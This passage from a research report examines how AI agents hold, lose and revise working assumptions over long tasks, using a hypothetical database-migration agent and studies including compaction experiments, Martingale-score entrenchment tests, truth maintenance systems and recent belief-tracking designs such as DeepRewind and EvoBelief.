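But the summaries can't be the whole explanation. There was no clear link between how negative a summary was and whether the agent kept its plan, and agents using the other two methods often reached the same false conclusion. A likelier cause is that reading Pi's code easily raises doubts about the plan, and answering them takes more work. Six of the 15 agents without compaction raised the same doubts, but they still had the answer in their history and soon moved on. After compaction, an agent could raise the doubts again without working out the answer.

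Agents did better when they remembered what they were looking for. Among runs with compaction in which the agent reread the relevant code, it kept the plan in 65 of 76 if it had already mentioned the idea, and in 38 of 86 if it hadn't. The code was the same in both groups. This comparison is exploratory, and some of the difference might be because the agents that had mentioned the idea were more diligent.

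An agent could recover its plan without the original statement of its decision. When Woolford and Suzuki removed transparent-compact-pi's access to earlier reasoning, the agent still kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the other two methods combined. Its visible remarks and searches showed what it had been planning to do. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model, the agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with this restricted version and in none with the default summary.

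Asking directly was even more effective, but few agents did it. In six runs with the full version, the agent recovered the old plan from its earlier reasoning. In five of these, the agent asked immediately and kept the plan. In the sixth, it asked only after settling on another approach. When the researchers removed the text explaining what compaction had taken out and how to recover it, no agent asked about its earlier design, although the recovery tool was still available.

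All of this evidence comes from one session, and Woolford designed the method that did best. But the researchers registered their main tests in advance, and the models that scored the runs couldn't see which method each run had used. Their technique of replaying a run from a chosen moment could also help overseers test what an agent is relying on.

In Bratman's theory, a plan should stay settled until there is a reason to reopen it. The coding agent reopened its plan without a new reason, and the migration agent treated an open question as settled even though it had no new evidence.

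### The record of how a claim was held

Both agents lost information about how they held a claim, and how much that matters depends on the kind of claim. A belief loses relatively little when a model shortens it to a bare sentence, because an agent holds a belief in every context and the sentence doesn't need to specify one. If the migration agent had restored the backup and counted the tables, it could have shortened its note to "backup covers all tables" and still acted correctly on the third day, as long as nobody had changed the backup since.

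A summary needs to record the limits of an acceptance as well as the claim. The agent accepted that the backup was complete for the purpose of copying, and only until it was time to delete. Without those limits, the sentence about the backup is the same one an agent that believed the claim would have written. The next reader is usually the same model with a new context window, and it can't tell from the sentence whether the claim was believed or only accepted. It also can't recover the original credence of 0.9, because an agent that was certain could have written the same words.

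Kwon's four fields would preserve part of this. The certainty field could hold "unverified", but the format has no value for a claim that the agent adopted itself in order to plan, and no place for the purpose or the point at which it should stop relying on the claim. A note for the migration agent would need at least two more lines:

```
CLAIM:     nightly backup covers all tables
SOURCE:    none; logs show only that the job finishes
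CERTAINTY: assumed
AS_OF:     first evening
USE FOR:   copying tables
CHECK BY:  before any deletion
```

Nobody has tested whether the last two lines of the note would survive compaction. They resemble instructions about how to work, which summaries often lose, so it would be safer for the program to copy the whole note into each new context window than to rely on the summariser. Even a complete note wouldn't mark the other claims that depend on it. For example, "No separate copy needed" follows from the assumption about the backup, and the agent could later treat it as a fact unless it also records that dependence.

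## Do agents give up early assumptions when the evidence turns against them?

Summaries often drop the warning that came with an assumption, but an agent can also become overconfident in an assumption when it still has the full record. Suppose the migration agent's context window holds all three days of work. On the third morning it can still read its first note, including the reminder to confirm before deleting anything. It could still have become too sure of the backup, because it may have counted its own restatements of the assumption as new evidence or taken the work it built on the assumption as a sign that it was true.

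### Counting one claim several times

Since writing that note, the agent has repeated the claim that the backup covers everything in three other places: its schedule, a status report and a checklist for the deletion. When it looks back, it finds the claim in four places, which can seem like stronger evidence than finding it in one.

The effect of evidence is easiest to work out in odds. A credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose three engineers had inspected the backup separately and each had reported that it was complete. If such a report is three times more likely when the backup is complete than when it isn't, the odds become 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a credence of 0.996.

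Unlike the three engineers, the schedule, the status report and the checklist add no evidence, because the agent copied the claim into them from its first note. It would have written the same sentences if the backup had a gap, so they multiply the odds by 1 and leave the credence at 0.9. The table shows what happens on day three if the agent counts them as independent reports. As before, a mistake would take up 40 hours and a check takes half an hour.

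| Restatements counted as evidence | Odds | Credence | Expected loss without a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 4 hours | Check |
| **One** | 27 to 1 | 0.964 | 1.4 hours | Check |
| **Two** | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.49 hours | Skip the check |
| **Three** | 243 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.16 hours | Skip the check |

Two restatements are enough to make the agent skip the check. After three, it would think a half-hour check worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 122 hours.

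The factor of three is only an example, and an agent is unlikely to multiply odds in its notes. But the text in its context window does influence what it does next. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, adding one sentence usually changed a model's move.

A repeated claim is easier to mistake for independent evidence when several agents work together. For example, one agent might check a system's backup logs and save a note about them in a shared memory store. If two other agents read the note and repeat its claim in their own reports, an overseer sees three agents agreeing, although only one of them looked at the logs.

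### Building on the assumption

By the third day, the agent has a schedule with no time for a separate copy, and it has told the manager that it will finish on Thursday. Dropping the assumption would now disrupt both, and the agent should consider some of that disruption when deciding whether to test the backup. If the test means missing the evening's maintenance window and wasting three hours of other people's time, it uses 3.5 hours in total instead of half an hour. That is still slightly less than the expected loss of four hours from skipping it. The same test would have used much less time on the first day.

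None of this is evidence that the backup is complete, even if it looks like confirmation. Two more nights of clean logs don't help either, because the job would finish without errors whether or not it was set up to copy every table. The agent should become more confident only after an observation that would probably have come out differently if tables were missing, such as a count of the restored tables.

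Researchers use the term "premature commitment" for settling on a claim too early. According to *DeepRewind* (2026), such commitments shape an agent's later searches, choice of evidence, reasoning and writing. The paper proposes a way to repair the damage. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), which looks for signs of settling in a model's internal activity, uses the term only when settling early prevents useful revision.

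Psychologists have found something similar in people. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after being asked to explain or imagine it. Hirt and Markman write that people who have explained how a hypothetical outcome might come about usually rate it as more likely than people who were not asked to explain it. The researchers choose the outcome, so being asked to explain it is not evidence that it will happen.

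Koehler argues that people do the task by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and seeing how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they represent the problem, judge the evidence and look for information in ways that favor the hypothesis over the alternatives. If he is right, any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it. Even supposing something for the sake of argument, which Bratman distinguishes from accepting it, could then leave people somewhat more confident in it.

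Each of these changes has a parallel in the migration agent's work. Its plan only covers the case where the backup is complete, it can treat clean logs as support for that assumption, and it spends its time examining the transfer instead of the backup. But the experiments were on people, so they can't show that a model's confidence rises in the same way or by as much. Models may have learned this tendency from human writing, and later training may have weakened or strengthened it.

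### Early guesses in conversation

Some of the first evidence that language models rely too much on their early guesses came from ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks both all at once and a piece at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say he needs three hours. If the user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the correct answer becomes five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

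Laban and Hayashi found that models performed 39 percent worse on average when instructions arrived in pieces rather than all at once, across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much larger. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, offered a complete solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily.

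Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem to some degree. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models on questions that required finding facts in a collection of documents. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the question arrived in pieces, and results varied 47 percent more from run to run. Early guesses can't account for all of this, because with some search methods, much of the loss in quality appeared when Handa and Azad reworded the question as a list of clues and gave the model the whole list at once.

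Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly whether a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter history didn't cause the improvement, since in a subset of 264 conversations scores rose by 0.069 with the one-word placeholder and by 0.068 when they repeated it to match the length of the original replies.

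They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the full instructions. In 63.7 percent of these, replacing at least one of the replies improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. They tried about six replies per conversation, so some of the improvements must be luck. But when they reran some of one model's conversations without any edits, the edited versions still did better on average. A model's earlier replies can evidently make a mistake persist, but the average harm is small.

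Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model, among other things, to put off answering while details are missing. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on tasks given in pieces.

In all these experiments, the user eventually supplies the missing detail without being asked. The migration agent has to go and find it.

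### How often false assumptions sink a long task

Wang and colleagues roughly counted the failures that false assumptions cause in long tasks. They built HORIZON, a set of tasks that can be made longer without changing their kind, and ran GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A model judge sorted the failures into seven types: trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, false assumptions, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and memory limits.

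Two people labelled the same 40 failures to test whether the types were clear enough to use. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model judge's labels agreed with one person's at 0.84, so the judge may have matched how that person distinguished the types more closely than the other person did.

False assumptions accounted for only 7.5 percent of GPT's failures on databases. On websites, they accounted for 5.4 percent of Claude's failures and 1.4 percent of GPT's. Across all domains, false assumptions and forgotten constraints together accounted for about 2.5 percent of GPT's failures and 4.4 percent of Claude's. Planning errors were far more common, at 65 percent for GPT and 47 percent for Claude.

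These shares probably understate the role of assumptions, because each failure is counted under only one type. Wang and colleagues include among their examples of planning errors an agent that drops a database's backup before it has finished moving the data. If the migration agent deleted the old tables and lost records, a judge might well call that a planning error too, although the plan was bad only because of what the agent assumed. The count also leaves out every run in which an agent relied on an unchecked assumption and happened to be right.

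Wang and colleagues observe false assumptions in both short and long tasks, and say that long tasks often amplify them. In one case, an agent saw "126 records found" in a shop's review report, took this for the number of reviews and submitted 126 as its answer, all within a few steps. They argue that in a longer task, an agent would reuse such an assumption many times and read its intermediate results as confirmation. However, this argument is part of how they define the failure, and they did not measure it. A count of failures also does not show how an agent would respond to evidence against its assumption.

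### Can one predict a model's next change of mind?

A rational agent can't expect its next piece of evidence to raise or lower its confidence on average. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it already has a reason to be more confident today. Suppose the migration agent has a credence of 0.9 that the backup is complete and is about to run a test restore that misses one gap in five. It has a 92 percent chance of finding no gap, which would raise its credence to about 0.98, and an 8 percent chance of finding one, which would lower its credence to zero. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.9, the same as before the test. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

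He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test for entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards what one already thinks. They recorded a model's credence before and after it reasoned about many questions, then found the straight line that best fitted the results:

change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale score, which should be zero for a rational agent. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in claims it already favours and more doubtful of the others. If M is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 on average, a credence of 0.9 will rise on average to 0.94 after one step of reasoning and 0.984 after two. For the migration agent, that would be almost enough to cancel the check on day three.

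He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in three settings. The models forecast real events, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to argue against them), and predicted from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference would accept it. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to doubt their first view, or told to argue only for it. Another model estimated the credence expressed in each step.

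| | Average score, reasoning step by step | Positive scores | Average score, debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting** | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 |
| **r/ChangeMyView** | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 |
| **Paper review** | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 |

(He and colleagues give 0.086 for step-by-step paper review, which is the average if one ignores the minus signs on the three negative scores. The table counts them as negative.)

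Entrenchment was common when models reasoned step by step, and weakest in forecasting, where the answer eventually becomes known. Debate seemed to remove it in forecasting but not in paper review. Telling models to doubt their first view made little difference overall. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing view, even though that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

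A positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning was at fault. A model that began with a cautious 0.7 when the evidence already justified 0.9 would also move predictably in the direction it was leaning. The forecasting results suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because the set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues did not find the same link in paper review.

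The study's main limit is that the models received no new outside evidence as they reasoned. It shows that a model's own reasoning can strengthen its view, but not that the model would keep that view if new evidence contradicted it.

### When new results keep arriving

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that did receive new facts. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the best candidate in each of seven sets of published experiments. One set had 1,728 possible combinations of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the catalyst) with several bases, solvents, concentrations and temperatures. The model picked a few combinations to try, received the published results, and picked again, for ten rounds.

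After each round, a second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular ligand, being part of the best combination. Akke and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the Martingale score for six of the seven sets. The scores were negative at every step, which is the opposite of entrenchment. The models overreacted to each batch of results, so options they had rated as likely tended to be rated lower later.

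A second measure supported this result. The models' beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The measure compares how much an agent's credences move with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For a rational agent, the two are equal on average. With two options, going straight from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.32 on both. Going from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again scores 0.96 for movement but still 0.32 for uncertainty removed.

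The first batch of results shifted the models' beliefs roughly three times as far as later batches did. Before that batch, the models had only what they knew from training, and much of that seems to have had little influence afterwards.

These models readily gave up what they first thought, but they rarely explored far from the results they already had, even when they meant to. They mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning and acted on that intention, but the combinations they chose were still close to those they had already tried. An extra instruction to consider uncertain candidates made no difference. Removing the table of past results from the prompt, while leaving the model a statistical tool that used those results, did help. Akke and colleagues conclude that models stick to the data in their context windows.

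### Why the two studies might disagree

The most likely explanation for the different results is that only one study gave the models new data. Without new data, a model can reason only from its first view, and each step can repeat and strengthen that view. Akke and colleagues also interpret the two results this way and see them as complementary.

The models' prior knowledge is a less promising explanation. Akke and colleagues ran the same searches with full chemical names, with generic labels such as "ligand_1", and with the chemistry disguised as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The models over-reacted in all three versions, so rich background knowledge wasn't enough to produce entrenchment.

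The kind of question may also matter. A chemical yield is a measured number, while an opinion from r/ChangeMyView leaves more room to find further arguments for one's own side. That would fit the lower scores He and colleagues found in forecasting.

The two studies also tested different models. DeepSeek R1, the only model in He and colleagues' tests trained to reason at length before answering, was significantly less entrenched than the others. All the models in Akke and colleagues' belief analysis reasoned this way, so newer training may have reduced entrenchment. Because no model appears in both studies, the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of receiving new data. An experiment could separate them by having the same current models reason alone about a forecasting question for several steps, then giving them news reports one at a time, and calculating the score for each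 stage.

Random errors in the judge's readings of a model's credence cannot explain the positive scores, because they push the score down. If the judge reads the credence as too high at one step, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have changed its mind. Such errors would therefore have made the entrenchment that He and colleagues found look smaller than it was. They could also make a rational agent seem to over-react, but Akke and colleagues corrected for this. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent, their correction brought the score from −0.035 to almost exactly zero.

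*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents doing online research also often abandon the direction they are searching in, which helps explain why a model's uncertainty halfway through a task poorly predicted whether it would fail. But agents can change their minds too late. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in simple, fully predictable environments and found that those that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong step. Agents that compared where different sequences of steps would lead recovered much more often.

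The migration agent receives many new results over three days, but none of them concern what the backup contains. On that question it is closer to a model reasoning alone, the setting in which He and colleagues found entrenchment. If it ran a test restore and got back only 39 of the 40 tables, it would probably drop the assumption at once. It might over-react and start to distrust the transfer too. But it may never run the restore, because nothing in three days of routine copying gives it a reason to check the backup.

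## How can a system record which conclusions rest on which assumptions?

Suppose the migration agent does run a test restore on the third morning and gets back only 39 of the 40 tables. It can drop its claim about the backup immediately, but its schedule and its promise to finish by Thursday also rest on that claim, and it may have told another team that they could wipe the old server. To repair its plan, the agent has to find everything that depends on the claim without throwing out unrelated work. AI researchers wrote programs for this kind of bookkeeping in the 1970s, and in 2026 several groups built new versions for language model agents.

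### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, which he published in full in 1979, stores each belief with the reasons for it and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. As Doyle (1994) recounts in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, the system labels an item "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if it doesn't. A reason has the form "A without B gives C", meaning that C should be "in" if every item in A is "in" and every item in B is "out".

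The "without" part of a reason lets a program make assumptions. The migration agent could record that "the backup job reports success", without "a table is missing from the backup", gives "the backup covers every table". It would then assume the backup is complete until it found a missing table. When the restore produces only 39 tables, the agent records "a table is missing from the backup", the reason fails, and the agent withdraws the assumption. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

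Doyle also required every item that is in to have a non-circular argument behind it. Suppose the agent leaves a separate copy out of its schedule because it assumes the backup covers everything, and later cites the schedule as evidence that the backup covers everything. If the original reason for the assumption fails, the two claims could still support each other, but Doyle's rule makes both go out.

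The table shows the migration step by step. The agent starts with three assumptions: the backup covers every database table (*backup*), the transfer script converts dates correctly (*dates*), and the remaining database tables will copy as fast as the first few did (*speed*).

| Conclusion | Direct reason | After the agent withdraws *backup* |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Someone can restore the old tables after deletion** | *backup* | Falls |
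| **2. The agent needs no separate copy** | 1 | Falls |
| **3. The dates in the new system are correct** | *dates* | Stands |
| **4. Copying will take ten hours** | *speed* | Stands |
| **5. The migration will finish by Thursday** | 2 and 4 | Falls |
| **6. The old tables are safe to delete** | 1 | Falls |
| **7. The other team can wipe the old server** | 6 | Falls |

A conclusion that loses its support may still be true. The migration might finish by Thursday even with three more hours of copying. If the agent makes its own copy and tests it, conclusion 1 has a new reason and is restored, along with 6 and 7.

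The same records help a program find the source of a contradiction. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described how a program can follow the recorded reasons for a belief back to the assumptions behind it and revise one of them. A simpler program would undo its most recent choice first. If it had made ten yes-or-no choices and the first was the mistake, it might try all 512 combinations of the other nine before changing the first.

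"Truth maintenance" is a slightly misleading name, and Doyle soon changed it to "reason maintenance". As he pointed out in 1983, the system only ensures that a program's beliefs fit the recorded reasons, and does not keep them consistent in any important sense. If the agent recorded the job's success as sufficient proof of a complete backup, with no "without" clause, the system would keep the assumption in even after the restore turned out to be incomplete.

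The items can stand for intentions or desires as well as beliefs. Doyle complained about theories that treated every default as a statement about what is highly likely. Early programs often made an assumption to speed up a search, because trying it would give them useful information even if it proved wrong. In this report's terms, the system could manage both acceptances and beliefs. But it labels both "in", so you couldn't tell from the label alone whether the agent believed the claim about the backup or only accepted it.

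### Several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's program has only one current state, so it has to relabel its items to show what would follow from different assumptions. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) avoids this by labelling each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it. The label for "the migration will finish by Thursday" would be {*backup*, *speed*}.

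Suppose the agent learns that the hosting company takes its own nightly snapshot of the whole server, and assumes someone could restore the tables from it (*snapshot*). "The old tables are safe to delete" then has two sets in its label, {*backup*} and {*snapshot*}. The label leaves out {*backup*, *snapshot*} because either assumption is enough on its own. The Thursday deadline also gets a second set, {*snapshot*, *speed*}. When the test restore reveals the missing table, the system rules out every set that contains *backup*. Both conclusions still hold under their other sets, so the agent doesn't have to derive them again.

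The system can also rule out combinations of assumptions. Earlier, the agent assumed a slow transfer when it booked a maintenance window and a fast one when it checked the load on the network. Doyle's program could hold both assumptions only in the same state. De Kleer's version can mark {*slow*, *fast*} as contradictory and keep both conclusions, because each rests on only one of the assumptions.

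These labels can take a very long time to compute. Provan (1988) showed that for almost all sets of rules, the time to find the smallest supporting sets grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. Even in those cases, finding a single consistent combination of assumptions can be quick.

### From written rules to language models

De Kleer's paper divides a reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them. The truth maintenance system receives only symbols and the links between them, not what the symbols mean. Someone therefore has to write rules that let the problem solver derive "safe to delete", and the problem solver has to report every step. If one step used a symbol for "backup covers all tables" and another used a different symbol for "every table is in the nightly backup", the truth maintenance system would treat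 them as unrelated unless someone linked them.

A language model can recognise that the two sentences mean the same thing. It can also read a log, a status report and a half-finished plan and propose which parts depend on which, so nobody has to write the rules beforehand. But these links are guesses, and the model can easily miss one that a report only implies. If a link is missing, a truth maintenance system won't withdraw the conclusion when the assumption behind it is dropped.

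### DeepRewind

*DeepRewind* applies this idea to agents that research a question on the web and write a report. It adds a control layer to an existing program, Open Deep Research, without changing how that program searches or writes.

The layer keeps a graph of the agent's work in which every item has a type. Sources and evidence come from outside, while claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and pieces of draft come from the agent. Links record that one item supports, contradicts or depends on another. A language model proposes changes to the graph, but it may not create or rewrite sources or evidence, so it can't turn an assumption into an observation by rewording it. The layer marks items as contested, stale or retracted but never deletes them, so the old versions stay in the record.

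Before the agent commits to a claim, the model predicts how doing so would change the graph. The program then scores how hard the commitment would be to undo:

```
irreversibility = (narrowing + information loss + recovery cost) / 3
risk = irreversibility × (1 − chance that later steps expose a contradiction)
```

*Narrowing* is how much the commitment would reduce the agent's uncertainty among competing hypotheses, as a share of the greatest possible uncertainty. *Information loss* is the share of the evidence, weighted by reliability, that contradicts the claim. *Recovery cost* rises by 0.15 for each plan, draft or other conclusion the agent would have to withdraw or redo, up to a maximum of 1. The agent may commit if the risk is at most 0.35, but never to a claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a score near the middle.

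Raising the migration agent's credence from 0.9 to certainty gives a narrowing of 0.47. The agent has no evidence against the backup, so the information loss is zero. Five conclusions in the table above depend on the assumption, so the recovery cost is 0.75. The irreversibility score is the average of these three values, about 0.41.

Whether the agent may commit then depends on what it plans to do next. If it plans a test restore with an 80 percent chance of exposing a gap, the risk is 0.41 × 0.2, or 0.08, and it may commit. If it plans no test and has only a 10 percent chance of noticing a gap, the risk is 0.37 and the layer blocks the commitment. This is sensible for the first evening, but the design doesn't force the agent to run the planned test. The layer reopens a commitment only when it receives contrary evidence, so if the agent skipped the test, the commitment would stand.

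"Irreversibility" here also covers only the agent's own notes and drafts. Five lost conclusions count as equally hard to recover from whether they lead to a paragraph that needs rewriting or to the deletion of a company's customer records. An agent that acts on the world would also need to account for the loss used in the checking rule.

When reliable evidence against an accepted claim pulls its score below 0.5, the program retracts the commitment to that claim, along with any reasons that supported nothing else. It marks the plans and drafts that depended on the commitment as stale, and keeps findings that have independent support. This step follows fixed rules and needs no further call to a language model, much as in Doyle's system.

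The paper illustrates the whole process with a report on whether nuclear power or renewables with storage would better support clean electricity grids. The agent is about to commit to renewables, which have a probability of 0.62, against 0.38 for a mix that includes nuclear. The layer recommends waiting, and the agent searches for evidence on how storage performs in extreme weather. If it had already committed and drafted a conclusion, a rollback would mark the draft as stale and keep the evidence on both sides.

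### How well DeepRewind worked

The researchers tested DeepRewind on two sets of 100 research tasks, using four models. On average, the share of findings on a reference list that appeared in the finished reports rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of the reports' findings that matched the list rose by 3.1 points. The reports still missed most of the listed findings. On one set, the best model, GPT-5.4, went from finding 36.5 percent of them to 40.3 percent. DeepRewind increased running time by 14 percent and the amount of text the models processed by about 5 percent.

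With GPT-4o, the share of accepted commitments that later evidence invalidated fell from 31.7 percent for the original agent to 13.1 percent for DeepRewind. When the agent had to start from the least plausible of five answers, the share fell from 46.4 to 20.2 percent. The researchers also planted false leads at the start of some runs. The original agent avoided committing to a planted claim without independent support in 38 to 61 percent of these runs, depending on the kind of lead, while DeepRewind did so in 72 to 83 percent.

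To find out which part was responsible, the researchers switched parts of the layer off.

| Version, with GPT-4o | Commitments later invalidated | Listed findings in the report, first task set |
|---|---|---|
| **Original agent** | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| **Graph only** | 31.5% | 16.3% |
| **Graph and predictions, without acting on them** | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| **Rollback without blocking** | 31.2% | 17.8% |
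| **Blocking without rollback** | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| **Full DeepRewind** | 13.1% | 19.6% |

Keeping a record by itself made almost no difference, and most of the benefit came from refusing to commit. Rollback improved the reports a little. It could hardly have lowered the figures in the middle column, because a commitment still counts as invalidated after the program repairs the damage.

The researchers never checked the model's predictions against what would have happened to the agent's reasoning after a different choice, since no record of that exists. The scores may therefore work for reasons other than the ones the formula suggests. For example, a rule that simply made the agent wait longer might achieve some of the same gain, but the researchers did not test one.

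The measure of premature commitment is also close to DeepRewind's own rollback rule. A commitment counts as premature if reliable contrary evidence turns up later in the run and pulls the claim's score below 0.5, which is exactly the condition that triggers a rollback. The researchers applied this test to both agents after each run had finished, so DeepRewind did not assess its own performance during the run, but the test still used DeepRewind's definition of a bad commitment. The improvement in the reports is better evidence because it was measured with the benchmarks' own scoring procedures.

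That definition also misses errors that no one looks for. If a migration agent never tested its backup, it would never find the contrary evidence, so its commitment would not count as premature. An agent could therefore improve its score by not investigating questions it had already decided.

### Other ways of storing what an agent thinks

DeepRewind stores reasons and dependencies. Other recent designs focus more on maintaining a description of the agent's current situation, which the agent reads instead of a long history or alongside one.

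*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two models. One maintains a list of short claims about the world, and the other chooses actions after reading only the goal, the latest observation and that list. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The migration agent's list might include "the nightly job finishes without errors" (confirmed) and "the backup covers every table" (probable).

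Kwon's labelled memory format also gave certainty its own field, but nobody had tested whether agents would act on it. Agent-BRACE offers some evidence that they can learn to. Singh and colleagues trained both models together and rewarded the acting model for finishing the task. Performance fell when they removed the full range of labels. In text-based games, the method succeeded 72.8 percent of the time with one small model and 79.3 percent with another, 14.5 and 5.3 points higher than the same models trained only to choose actions. The labels also became more accurate during a game, while the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 percent.

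That rise is reassuring because accuracy improved too; the same rise would appear if the agent were merely starting to treat its assumptions as facts. Singh and colleagues could train for accuracy by rewarding claims that matched the game program's record of where every object is, but a company moving its database has no such record to check an agent's claims against.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Progression of States that needs no training. It records objects, their states and the relations between them, and gives each state or relation a source, a degree of confidence and any available evidence. It also keeps one list of what the agent still has to find out and another of what the agent still has to do. For example, the question "Does the backup cover every table?" would stay on the first list until the agent had an answer, even while it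 didn't affect the agent's work.

A checker called the Belief Sentinel examines each update before the agent adopts it. It looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that the evidence doesn't support. The agent then revises the update. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the system correctly diagnosed 38.8 percent of 103 software failures. That figure fell to 31.1 percent when Luo and colleagues removed the checks, and it was 24.3 percent when the model worked from its full history instead. In medical diagnosis, removing the checks lowered accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point.

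With this bookkeeping, the system used five times as many tokens as the plain agent on the software failures, although the part that chose actions used a fifth fewer. The checker is the same model as the agent with different instructions, so it may accept the same unsupported claims.

### Making a claim earn its influence

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about what an agent may rely on. The system stores hypotheses of the form "under this condition, this action has this result", along with the situations each one covers, a way to test it and a record of the evidence. A new hypothesis may prompt an experiment, but the agent may use it in planning only after enough independent tests, in different episodes and with different objects. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows the hypothesis or stops the agent from planning with it.

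Two details would guard against errors described earlier in this report: the event that suggested a hypothesis can't validate it by itself, and success from following a rule doesn't count as new support for that rule. An agent that kept records this way couldn't become more confident in its backup just because three days of work that relied on it had gone smoothly.

EvoBelief did well in simulated worlds. In one grid game, the key that opened a door changed without notice halfway through a series of 40 episodes. On new versions of the harder games, EvoBelief solved 69.6 percent of episodes, compared with 1.3 percent for a version that couldn't use learned rules. In a simulated laboratory, it worked out the law that governed a reactor and completed 83.3 percent of the standard tasks, while the other agents completed none.

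But EvoBelief applies this caution only to general rules about how an environment behaves. A claim about the present situation, such as that this particular backup is complete, would go in a separate record that the system resets after each episode. The requirement for repeated tests doesn't apply to such claims. It would be hard to extend to them, because a company migrates a given database once and the agent can't delete the tables in several episodes to test whether the backup is complete. Wang and colleagues say that costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval.

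### Hypotheses that people can't read

A written list of hypotheses leaves things out, and each rewrite may drop an unlikely possibility. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores an agent's hypotheses as vectors, the lists of numbers that a model computes with internally. One vector holds what all the hypotheses share, and several others hold how they differ. After each action, the system compares each hypothesis's prediction with what happened, then updates the vectors and their weights. The acting model receives the hypotheses separately because an average of "the laptop is on the bed" and "the laptop is in the drawer" would describe neither location.

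The method succeeded on 83.5 percent of simulated science tasks, compared with 61.5 percent for the best method that Ding and colleagues trained for comparison, which kept its notes in words. On a set of household tasks, it was also more than twice as fast as that comparison method, because it only had to write its next action.

Ding and colleagues also tested Agent-BRACE on the household tasks, where it succeeded 30.5 percent of the time. The model underlying LAMB reached 62.5 percent after training with its full history. Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the result is a reason to doubt that the gains from labelled claims carry over easily to new settings.

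An overseer couldn't find a line about the backup in LAMB's memory. The system might give a large weight to a vector for "complete" and a small one to a vector for "gap", but training doesn't guarantee that each vector has a meaning anyone could put into words. If the small weight drifted to zero without new evidence, nobody reading the agent's records would notice.

The table compares the four designs.

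| | What it stores | What checks a new claim | Main limit for tracking assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-BRACE** | Short claims with certainty labels | Rewards during training | Training needs a world whose true state is known |
| **Progression of States** | States and relations with sources and confidence, plus open questions | A second instance of the same model | Five times the tokens in one test |
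| **EvoBelief** | General rules with their tests and evidence | Repeated independent tests | Leaves out claims about the present situation |
| **LAMB** | Weighted hypotheses in vectors | How well each one predicts what happens | People can't read it |

### Writing assumptions down as assumptions

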